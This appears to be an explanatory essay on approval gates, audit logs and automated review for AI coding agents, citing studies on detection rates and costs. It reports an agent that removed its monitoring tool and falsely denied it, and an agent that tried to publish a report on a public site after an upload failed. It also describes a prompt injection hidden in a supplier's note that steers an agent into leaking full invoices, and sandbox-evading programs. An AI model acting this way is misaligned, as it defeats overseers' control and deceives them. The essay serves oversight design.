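For `npm test`, the trail should include the script the command ran, since the agent may have edited it a moment earlier. AWS recommends storing everything the reviewer needs, including the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences, before notifying them. A record assembled after an incident may contain facts the reviewer never had. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also proposes that developers log the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced the agent. These logs could show, for instance, that an attacker's text on a web page led to a harmful proposal.

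The entries also need a shared identifier, so that an investigator can match an approval to the action that followed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm comes from a sequence of steps, so an audit must preserve their order. For example, an agent's reading an access token and later uploading a file may not be alarming separately, but together they could be a leak.

### How a tamper-evident log works

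A *hash* is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a logging format that uses hashes to link the entries:

1. The software writes the first entry, which has no earlier entry to refer to.
2. Before writing the second entry, it computes the hash of the whole first entry and stores that hash in the second.
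3. It does the same each time, so that entry N contains the hash of entry N − 1.
4. To check the log, someone recomputes every hash and compares it with the copy in the next entry. The first mismatch shows where the chain breaks.

Suppose entry 41 records that a programmer rejected a command, and someone later changes "rejected" to "approved". The hash of entry 41 no longer matches the copy stored in entry 42. The forger can update the copy, but that changes the hash of entry 42, so they must also update the copy in entry 43, and so on to the end of the log.

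Someone who controls the whole log can make all of these corrections, or delete the last few entries, and the log will still pass the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, therefore recommends copying the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. The only entries a forger can then rewrite without detection are those added since the last copy. If the people who run the log also control that storage, outsiders still have to trust them.

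### Why one writer isn't enough

A hash chain protects an entry only after it is written, so it can't show whether the entry was true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding agent Aider, then made the software write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

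Records can also be incomplete without forgery. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, the software rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with the unmodified software, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made and gave no sign that anything was missing.

People can't reliably find such faults by reading carefully. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and showed every record to three people. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. The best AI model detected about half of the alterations.

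Keeping a second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues separately recorded the messages between the model and the software running it, then compared that record with the agent's own. On one set of runs, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. But none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

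Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an audit sometimes needs a log written by something other than the agent. For example, an agent's log could be identical in two months, even though the agent sent only approved emails in the first month and also sent an unapproved, unlogged one in the second. Someone who reads only that log can't tell the two months apart, so they can't conclude that a person approved every email. The mail server's log would show the extra message.

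An agent's account of what it did can't replace audit records. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had removed a monitoring tool and then "falsely claimed" that it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Repair, deterrence, learning and responsibility

An audit trail can help in four ways, and a company that relies on one should be clear about which it expects.

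With an audit trail, a company can repair harm it would otherwise have missed or been unable to trace. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong branch of a code repository, the log shows which branch it deleted and when, so someone can restore it.

People may also be more careful if they expect someone to read the log. More careful proposers would lower k, the rise in harmful proposals that the gate causes, and more careful reviewers would raise c, the catch rate.

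Records of past harm help people prevent more of it. Anthropic could test its automated classifier on 52 real overeager actions because someone had recorded them. A new rule that blocks a common mistake can keep preventing harm, though it comes too late for whoever suffered from the first one.

Finally, a trail can help people decide who was responsible. This may help a customer get compensation, but it doesn't reduce the harm unless it also deters someone. People can also easily read too much into an approval. In an example constructed by Zhao, an agent emails a document to a press address after its chat window logs a confirmation from an employee's account. The company's policy requires a separate permission from a server that the agent doesn't control, and that server has no record of one. Zhao quotes a draft internet standard under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute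 authorization". Even a valid permission wouldn't show what the employee understood when they gave it.

Missing records need similar care. If the permission server had lost its log for that hour, an auditor couldn't tell whether anyone had approved the email. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate fault and leave the question of approval open.

### How much of the log someone has to read

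Repair is the easiest of these benefits to add to the earlier formula. Let x be the share of the remaining harm that the company undoes because of the log. Harm relative to having neither a gate nor a log is then

(1 + k)(1 − c)(1 − x).

To undo harm, someone has to read about the action, recognise that it was harmful, and recover what was lost. So

x = share of actions read × share of harms spotted × share of loss recoverable.

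Suppose a gate leads people to propose 30% more harmful actions (k = 0.3), and the reviewer catches 5% of them (c = 0.05). Without a log, harm is 1.3 × 0.95 = 1.235 times the baseline. To bring it back to the baseline, x must be at least 1 − 1/1.235, or about 0.19.

If a reviewer reads a random 5% of the log, spots 60% of the harmful actions in that sample and recovers half of each loss, x is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.015. Reading the whole log, with the same detection and recovery rates, raises x to 0.30.

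| Share of actions read | x | Harm relative to no gate and no log |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.235 |
| 5% | 0.015 | 1.22 |
| 63% | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.86 |

Spot-checking 5% of the log therefore offsets almost none of the damage, and the company has to read nearly two-thirds of the log to offset all of it. At 30 seconds an entry, reading 1,000 commands takes more than eight hours a month, as long as carefully reading 1,000 approval prompts.

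Log readers have some advantages over reviewers at the gate. They can take breaks without holding up the agent, read the riskiest entries first, and often see what the action did. The value of x depends on the share of *harmful* actions that someone reads, so if software picks out 5% of the entries and these include half of the harmful ones, x rises from 0.015 to 0.15. In this example, harm would still be about 5% above the baseline.

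The log can't repair irreversible harm. If an agent publishes customers' medical records, the company can find out exactly what happened, but it can't make the records private again. Even if somebody reads everything and spots 60% of the harm, the company needs to recover at least 32% of the average loss, weighted by the size of each loss, to break even.

Delay also reduces what the company can recover. If it keeps backups for two weeks and somebody reads the log once a month, that person will find about half of the deletions after the last backup containing the missing data is gone. The Singapore Consensus recommends automatic alerts based on the log, which could shorten the delay for harms that software can recognise.

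Deterrence could be much more effective than repair. If k fell from 0.3 to 0.05 because people knew they would be audited, harm would be 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, about the same as the baseline, even if the company never recovered anything. The case for a log may therefore depend on whether expecting an audit makes people more careful.

### Audits of Indonesian roads

The best evidence that audits deter people comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), a study of 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told 283 randomly chosen villages that auditors would certainly come.

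Olken then measured how much money went missing. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate the quantity of materials, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what each village claimed to have spent.

The unexplained share of road spending was 27.7% in ordinary villages and 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. If audits had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. Including smaller works such as drains and retaining walls gave a similar difference and stronger statistical evidence.

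Villages that auditors also visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards. Olken concludes that losses fell because of the threat of an audit, not because of any corrections the auditors imposed.

All the villages had to file accounts of their spending, with or without an audit. In the ordinary villages, more than a quarter of the money went missing anyway. A company that keeps a complete log but rarely reads it is in a similar position.

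Olken's main estimate is a fall of about 31%. If harmful actions fell by that much, harm in the earlier example would drop from 1.235 to about 0.86. But one version of Olken's analysis found a smaller fall, from 27.7% to about 22.9%, which chance could more easily explain. That is a reduction of about 17%, which would leave harm at about 1.02, just short of breaking even.

Even when an audit was guaranteed, about a fifth of the money remained unexplained. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were usually procedural, such as missing receipts, and couldn't prove theft. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose. Similarly, a team may not worry much about an audit if the worst outcome is a note about incomplete records.

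Audited villages also gave more jobs to relatives of project officials, a practice the auditors didn't examine. The relatives may have been better workers, but Olken suggests that officials may have replaced one kind of corruption with another. People who know that somebody reads an AI agent's command log could likewise move risky work to a tool the log doesn't cover.

An audit rate for villages works differently from one for commands. A 4% chance of an audit meant that most villages would never see an auditor. If a company reads 5% of every team's commands, every team faces some checking, but any one harmful command still has a 95% chance of going unread. If a team runs 10 harmful commands in a month, the auditor has about a 40% chance of reading at least one.

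### Accountability and inattention

Stealing from a road project is a deliberate choice, but a programmer who approves by reflex may not be aware of making a choice. Experiments on automation bias are therefore closer to what happens at an approval gate, and their results are mixed.

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that there is little research on accountability in work with automation.

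Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of planes with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They made some pilots more accountable than others, but this had no significant effect on performance. One possible reason is that professional pilots already feel accountable, so an experimenter can't add much.

Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also emphasise people's own sense of being accountable. But Mosier and colleagues found the pattern only when they looked back through their data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

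Telling reviewers that the company logs their decisions may therefore not make them more attentive. A company that expects audits to cut k from 0.3 to 0.05 should measure the effect, for instance by auditing a random half of its teams first. In the same example, audits could also bring harm back to the baseline by raising the catch rate, but the rate would have to rise from 5% to 23%.

The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A reviewer may do the same after an incident and honestly describe a warning that wasn't on the screen. This is a good reason to store what the reviewer saw instead of asking them later.

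### Who should read the log

An auditor who depends on the people being audited has a reason to go easy on them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each plant had to hire a private auditor to measure its pollution and report to the regulator. The researchers had an independent agency repeat some of the measurements, and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit.

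They changed the system for a random half of the plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had the independent agency recheck a random 20% of their readings. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The same auditors reported more honestly at these plants than at others, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Because all four changes took effect at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though the researchers found some separate evidence that the accuracy payments helped.

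Before the experiment, the regulator thought the reports so unreliable that its review of them was "mostly pro forma". Unreliable records can stay that way because nobody bothers to read them, which leaves little reason to improve them.

Letting the team that runs an AI agent choose who audits the agent's log and decide whether to rehire them would be equivalent to Gujarat's old system. Instead, someone outside the team could assign the auditor, and a second person could recheck a random sample of the auditor's verdicts. The results in Gujarat support this arrangement, though a pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an agent's action was harmful.

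### Logging without a gate

The main objection to defending a gate by its audit trail is that logging doesn't need a gate. Software can record an unreviewed action as easily as one a person has approved, so the fair comparison is between a gate with a log and a log alone.

Let x₀ be the share of harm that a company undoes with a log alone. If the log by itself doesn't change what people propose, harm with both, relative to the log alone, is

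(1 + k)(1 − c)(1 − x)/(1 − x₀).

If the log is equally useful with and without the gate, x equals x₀ and they cancel, leaving the original (1 + k)(1 − c). So if a gate is worse than no gate, adding the same log to both leaves it worse by the same proportion. In the example, that proportion is 23.5%, however much of the log someone reads.

| Arrangement | Harm if someone reads 5% | Harm if someone reads everything |
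|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 0.985 | 0.70 |
| Gate and log | 1.22 | 0.86 |

With both the gate and the log, harm is 14% below the baseline (the last figure in the bottom row). Removing the gate and keeping the log would bring harm down further, to 30% below the baseline, so the 14% reduction doesn't show that the log makes the gate worth keeping.

Deterrence doesn't necessarily favour the gate either. If audits reduce k from 0.3 to 0.05 by removing the extra carelessness that the gate caused, the gate and log together do about as well as a log alone, which doesn't cause that carelessness. If audits instead make people more careful in general, they would also help without a gate. The same proportional fall in harmful proposals, about 19%, would reduce harm to 0.81 with a log alone, compared with 0.9975 with the gate and log together.

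The trail can justify the gate only if the approval record makes the log more useful. In the example, x would have to rise from 0.30 to about 0.43 for the gate and log together to do as well as the log alone. If someone already reads everything and can recover half of each loss, the approval record would have to raise the share of harmful actions they spot from 60% to 87%.

### What an approval record adds

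An approval record includes the proposals that the reviewer rejected. A log alone would lack these, because they never ran and so left no effects to find. They can reveal a recurring fault in the agent before it does any damage, although a reviewer who catches only 5% of bad proposals won't provide many.

It can also show that someone authorised an action beforehand, provided a component outside the agent's control records the approval and the exact details of the action. This helps a company tell whether an agent exceeded its permissions or did what somebody had agreed to. Zhao points out that approving several clearly specified actions together can leave an equally checkable record, so this benefit doesn't require a separate prompt for every command.

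The times of the decisions can expose poor review, but only if someone looks at them. They did expose it at Cigna, where journalists brought the practice to the public's attention.

Seeing an approval in the log may also lead the auditor to assume that the action was carefully checked and to look at it less closely. If this cut the share of harms the auditor spotted from 60% to 40%, harm with the gate and a fully read log would rise from 0.86 to about 0.99, while a log alone would still bring harm down to 0.70. To prevent this, the company could hide the approval until the auditor has judged the action.

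If investigators don't check what was on the reviewer's screen, they can treat the signature as proof that the reviewer was at fault. This makes the reviewer a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

### Privacy and the AI Act

An audit trail detailed enough to reconstruct an incident can itself do harm. It may contain customers' letters, passwords typed into commands, and a minute-by-minute account of the reviewer's working day, all of which a thief would get by copying the log.

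Sharif's format stores hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs instead of the text. Someone who has the original text can check it against its hash, but an investigator who has only the log can't recover a command except by guessing it. The company therefore has to keep the text somewhere else if it wants to repair the damage. Hashes also give little protection to short, predictable text, because anyone with the log can compute the hash of `npm test` and search for it.

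*aiAuthZ* offers a compromise in which the log stores sensitive details encrypted, and the hash chain covers a fingerprint of those details instead of the encrypted text. After a set period, the software erases the encrypted details and records the erasure in the log. The chain still passes the check, and the log still shows what the system decided and when. But the company can no longer use the erased details to repair harm or learn from it, so the period should be long enough for it to do both.

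Protecting reviewers' privacy can also conflict with holding them responsible. Sharif recommends identifying the people who override an agent by a role or pseudonym. The company can do the same for reviewers, to protect them from casual monitoring, and let a few people look up the name after an incident.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they are in use. This requirement starts on the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the Act's rules on human oversight. Like those rules, it would not normally cover a coding agent.

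Article 12 concerns the ability to keep a log, so a company can't assume that meeting it proves its human oversight works. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify who should write the records or which ones would settle a particular claim, such as that a person approves every email. Zhao adds that a log of confirmations is no evidence that reviewers understood the system's limits or stayed alert to automation bias, both of which Article 14 requires the system to make possible.

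Technical standards may eventually fill in some of the detail. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one was awaiting approval. Sharif's format is only an individual proposal, due to expire that month unless renewed. The proposal also gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duty, so a company using it as a guide to the Act would need to correct the date.

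## Deciding whether to repair, replace or remove a gate

When tests show that a reviewer catches very little, the company can ask, in this order, whether it can raise the catch rate, whether another control could do the job, and what would happen if it removed the gate.

For example, a team's agent makes 400 requests a week, of which 4 would be harmful if there were no gate. The gate has made people less careful (k = 0.25), so 5 are harmful. The reviewer catches 5% of those (c = 0.05), so 4.75 get through on average. This makes the gate worse than none, by about three harmful actions a month. The reviewer would have to catch 20% (0.25/1.25) of harmful requests for the gate to break even.

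This verdict depends on k, which the team can only estimate roughly. If k were 0.05, the gate would let through 3.99 harmful actions a week, about the same as no gate. Even then, it would take up the reviewer's time for no real benefit, so the team should try to improve on it in either case.

### Raising the catch rate

Sending the reviewer fewer requests wouldn't be enough to repair this gate. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did best early in a session, but even at their early catch rate of 17%, 5 × 0.83 = 4.15 harmful actions a week would still get through, slightly more than with no gate.

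Some evidence suggests that people like fewer, better-timed checks. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. People finished about 14% faster when the agent stopped for confirmation at calculated points than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the mid-task stops. But the study didn't measure how many harmful actions people caught, or compare these checks with approving every step.

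Another repair is to have people approve a whole plan instead of each command. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude explores the project and writes a plan, and normally can't edit the code until the programmer accepts it. Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests, but that doesn't show that they catch more harm when reviewing plans. When a programmer chooses "No, keep planning", Claude revises the plan, but a harmful step can remain if the programmer objected to something else.

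A plan also leaves out what the agent will do when something goes wrong. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Someone asked to approve a plan to upload the report would have had no reason to reject it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that experienced developers nevertheless treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the first option for accepting a plan also switches the session to auto mode where available, so the plan may be the last thing a person checks. No one has published a measurement of how many harmful plans people reject.

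Better evidence supports prompts that state the consequences of an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. An attacker's instructions, hidden in a supplier's note, lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

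Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
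| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted improvement over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. This arrangement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each version.

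The team's own reviewer might not do as well. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, compared with about 1% of the team's, and someone who approves by reflex won't read a statement of consequences either. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 400 requests a week would take nearly four hours, and a reviewer who rejected harmless requests as often as these volunteers did would turn down about 56 of them. The statements in the experiment were also always correct. In practice, software would generate them, and a confidently worded but wrong statement could mislead a reviewer who would otherwise have looked more closely.

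The company could also change the reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends choosing someone who doesn't benefit from the output they approve, and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Nobody has measured how these changes affect the approval of agents' actions. The nearest evidence is the pollution experiment in Gujarat, where auditors reported far more honestly once the plants no longer chose and paid them. But an independent reviewer from outside a coding project may not know which database is live.

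Warning reviewers about past incidents looks less promising. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more. Inspecting *diffs*, the lists of changed lines, was the only habit associated with more careful approval of several risky types of action. The survey can't show whether this habit makes people more careful, since careful people may be more likely to inspect diffs.

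The team can check any repair with a seeded test of about 50 requests. If the reviewer still fails, the team should look for another control.

### Sandboxes, prohibitions and automated review

A *sandbox* confines the agent to a limited environment, such as one folder with no internet access. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes layers of such limits, from the files an agent can reach to the money it can spend. A sandbox works no matter how inattentive the reviewer is, and it greatly reduces the number of approval requests.

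*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. An automated reviewer checked the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

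The sandbox doesn't prevent harm within its limits, such as deleting the project's files, and the automated reviewer never checks those actions. People also add exceptions to the sandbox when it gets in their way. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends allowing specific commands instead, such as the one that runs a project's tests.

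A *hard prohibition* blocks a type of action whatever the reviewer would have decided. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid commands that delete a folder and its contents. Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

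Prohibitions suit actions that are nearly always wrong and easy to recognise. They work less well for commands like `npm test`, whose effect depends on the project's own files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which rebuilds the program in one project and deletes the source code in another. A rule based only on the command's text would have to allow it in both projects or block it in both.

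*Automated review* uses an AI model to judge each action. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that also finds out what a command does before approving it:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's environment.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and where it tries to connect.
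3. It gives an AI model a short report of these effects, along with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly destroyed a file. With no approval step, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. Claude Code's auto mode reduced this to 62.7%, and Caper to 7.8%. Caper blocked only 1 of 102 matching tasks with a harmless tool. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, the harm rates were 19.7% with no approval step, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the auto mode figures don't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use.

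Another system tested showed the agent its changes after each command and let it undo them. It did worse than Caper, with harm in 35.3% of the tasks that had a hidden danger. On the more varied tasks, it did slightly worse than having no approval, partly because nobody can take back a password once it has been sent.

Caper can't undo effects outside its sandbox, such as a payment, so it has to prevent them during the trial run. A malicious program might also detect the sandbox and behave well until the trial ends. Wu, Chen and colleagues didn't test Caper against attackers who adapt in this way.

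### Manual and automated review in real use

Besides the tester experiment, the main evidence for automated review is Anthropic's comparison of real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

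The rates of serious, unrequested harm were 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, and manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Like the users' choice of mode, the flagging could distort this comparison by creating a difference where none exists. Imagine 10,000 sessions of each kind, with serious harm in 12 of each. If the safety systems flag 190 manual sessions and 500 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 12/190 = 6.3% and 12/500 = 2.4%. These match Anthropic's percentages, even though both kinds of review let through the same amount of harm. Automated sessions might attract more flags because they run for longer. Anthropic hasn't published the number of flagged sessions or the rate of harm among all sessions.

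The comparison shows that manual approval let some serious, unrequested harm through in real use. Together with the tester experiment, it suggests that automated review is better for routine commands, but it can't show how much better.

Automated reviewers still miss a lot. Anthropic's classifier let through 11% of dangerous commands in the tester experiment. It also missed 7% of Apollo Research's attacks, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions.

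In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (*pull request*, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this error.

### Testing the filter by the same standard

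Suppose the team replaces its reviewer with an automated filter that stops 80% of harmful actions. People trust the filter more than they trusted the reviewer, so k rises to 0.5 and the agent proposes 6 harmful actions a week. The filter lets through 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 harmful actions a week, compared with 4.75 at the old gate.

The team can choose the filter without a precise value for k. Harmful proposals would have to rise from 4 to 20 a week before the filter let through as many as the team would have had with no gate. False blocks should be tolerable too. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of its employees' real work. At that rate, the filter would wrongly block one or two of the team's requests a week.

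The team should still watch for wider use. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro runs three or four sessions at once, and left one working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, but it is natural to work this way when a gate no longer needs anyone present. In the team's case, requests could more than triple before total harm reached its level with no gate.

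If the filter stops working and nobody notices, people keep relying on it and all 6 harmful actions go through every week. That is more than with the old gate, and 50% more than with no gate.

Some failures are easy to detect because the filter returns no verdict. The team's rule should be to hold these actions rather than send them to the old reviewer, who would catch 5% of the 6 and let through 5.7. Claude Code similarly starts the session in Manual mode when auto mode is unavailable, for instance because Anthropic has temporarily turned it off. Where a delay could do harm, as with an urgent security fix, the team can name someone in advance to examine the few actions that can't wait.

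Old permission rules make a return to manual approval even riskier. The broad rules that Claude Code sets aside in auto mode apply again when the user switches to another mode. A programmer who once allowed all Python commands and now switches to Manual mode to check sensitive work won't get a prompt for those commands.

The filter could also keep answering but approve everything, perhaps after an update to its model. A limit on denials, like Claude Code's or the similar one in Codex (3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews), won't detect this, so the team should also set an alarm for too few denials. A working filter would block about 4.8 harmful requests and 1.6 harmless ones a week. If blocks occur independently, the chance of a week without any is about 0.2%, so such a week is a good reason to stop the agent and investigate.

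A partial failure is harder to spot, and detecting it requires planting harmful commands to see how many the filter catches. With k at 0.5, the filter is worse than no gate if it catches less than a third of harmful actions. In a test of 20 varied commands with a pass mark of 12, a filter that catches 80% of harmful actions fails about 1% of the time, and one that catches a third passes about 1% of the time. A script can run the test in an isolated environment, where an approved command does no damage.

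The table shows how much the timing matters, assuming the filter fails silently about once a year, every test detects the failure, and the team stops the agent immediately.

| Time between tests | Share of time the filter is dead | Harmful actions let through per week |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 37% | 3.0 |
| Three months | 11.5% | 1.75 |
| One month | 4% | 1.4 |
| One week | 1% | 1.25 |

Testing weekly instead of quarterly prevents about 26 harmful actions a year. Testing nightly would prevent only about two more, and would stop the agent by mistake three or four times a year instead of once every two years. Weekly tests therefore suit this team, with an extra test whenever somebody changes the filter's model or rules.

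The tests can also stop, as some airports' test reports did. The team can guard against this by making each pass expire after eight days. If the filter fails a test or its last pass expires, the software treats the filter as broken and holds every action that needs review.

### Why removing the gate may not restore the old baseline

A company with no suitable filter may consider removing the gate, but removal helps only once people have become careful enough to bring the number of harmful actions below the 4.75 a week that get through with the gate. The team calculated that 4 a week would get through without a gate, but that figure is for people who had never relied on one. If the team removed the prompts tomorrow and nobody changed their habits, 5 a week would get through.

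Developers may not add other safeguards unprompted. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy generally approved more actions without close review, and found no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. The team also can't count on its review of finished code to catch harmful actions, because an agent can read a password or delete a backup without leaving any trace in the code. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review.

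Any permissions that managers granted because of the gate also stay in place after the company removes it. If these permissions raised the average damage of a harmful action by 20%, 5 such actions do as much damage as 6 would have done before. The staff may be out of practice at the work they would have to take over. And if a law or contract promises human review, the company can't remove the gate without changing that promise.

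The change to auto mode in Claude Code offers a partial example of a staged withdrawal. Anthropic announced it on August 7, 2026, and started with individual and Team plans a week later. It left existing choices of mode in place unless users agreed to switch, and gave administrators at larger companies more time. By November 12, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), while scripted runs still started in Manual mode. A week's notice may be enough when a stronger check takes over. A team that is putting nothing in the gate's place needs longer, because its own habits have to change first. It could take three months:

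1. On the first day, tell everyone that the reviewer has been catching about 5% of harmful actions, and announce the dates on which the prompts will end.
2. In the first month, withdraw the permissions that people granted because of the gate, and delete saved rules that allow broad types of command.
3. In the second month, restore the checks that should come before a request. Programmers test risky commands on a copy of the database, someone other than the author reads any instruction that affects live systems, and staff practise restoring a backup without the agent.
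4. At the start of the third month, remove the prompts for actions that the team can easily reverse, in half of its projects. Compare these with the other half before going further.
5. At the end of the third month, remove the remaining prompts. Block irreversible actions, or have people carry them out themselves.

The prompts stay on during the first two months because the gate still catches a little, and removing it before habits change would make things worse. The team should also decide beforehand what would make it pause, such as a rise in commands that go beyond the task. It can't wait for a clear difference in the number of harmful actions, because to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5 a week to 4, it would need about 70 weeks of data before the change and another 70 after it.
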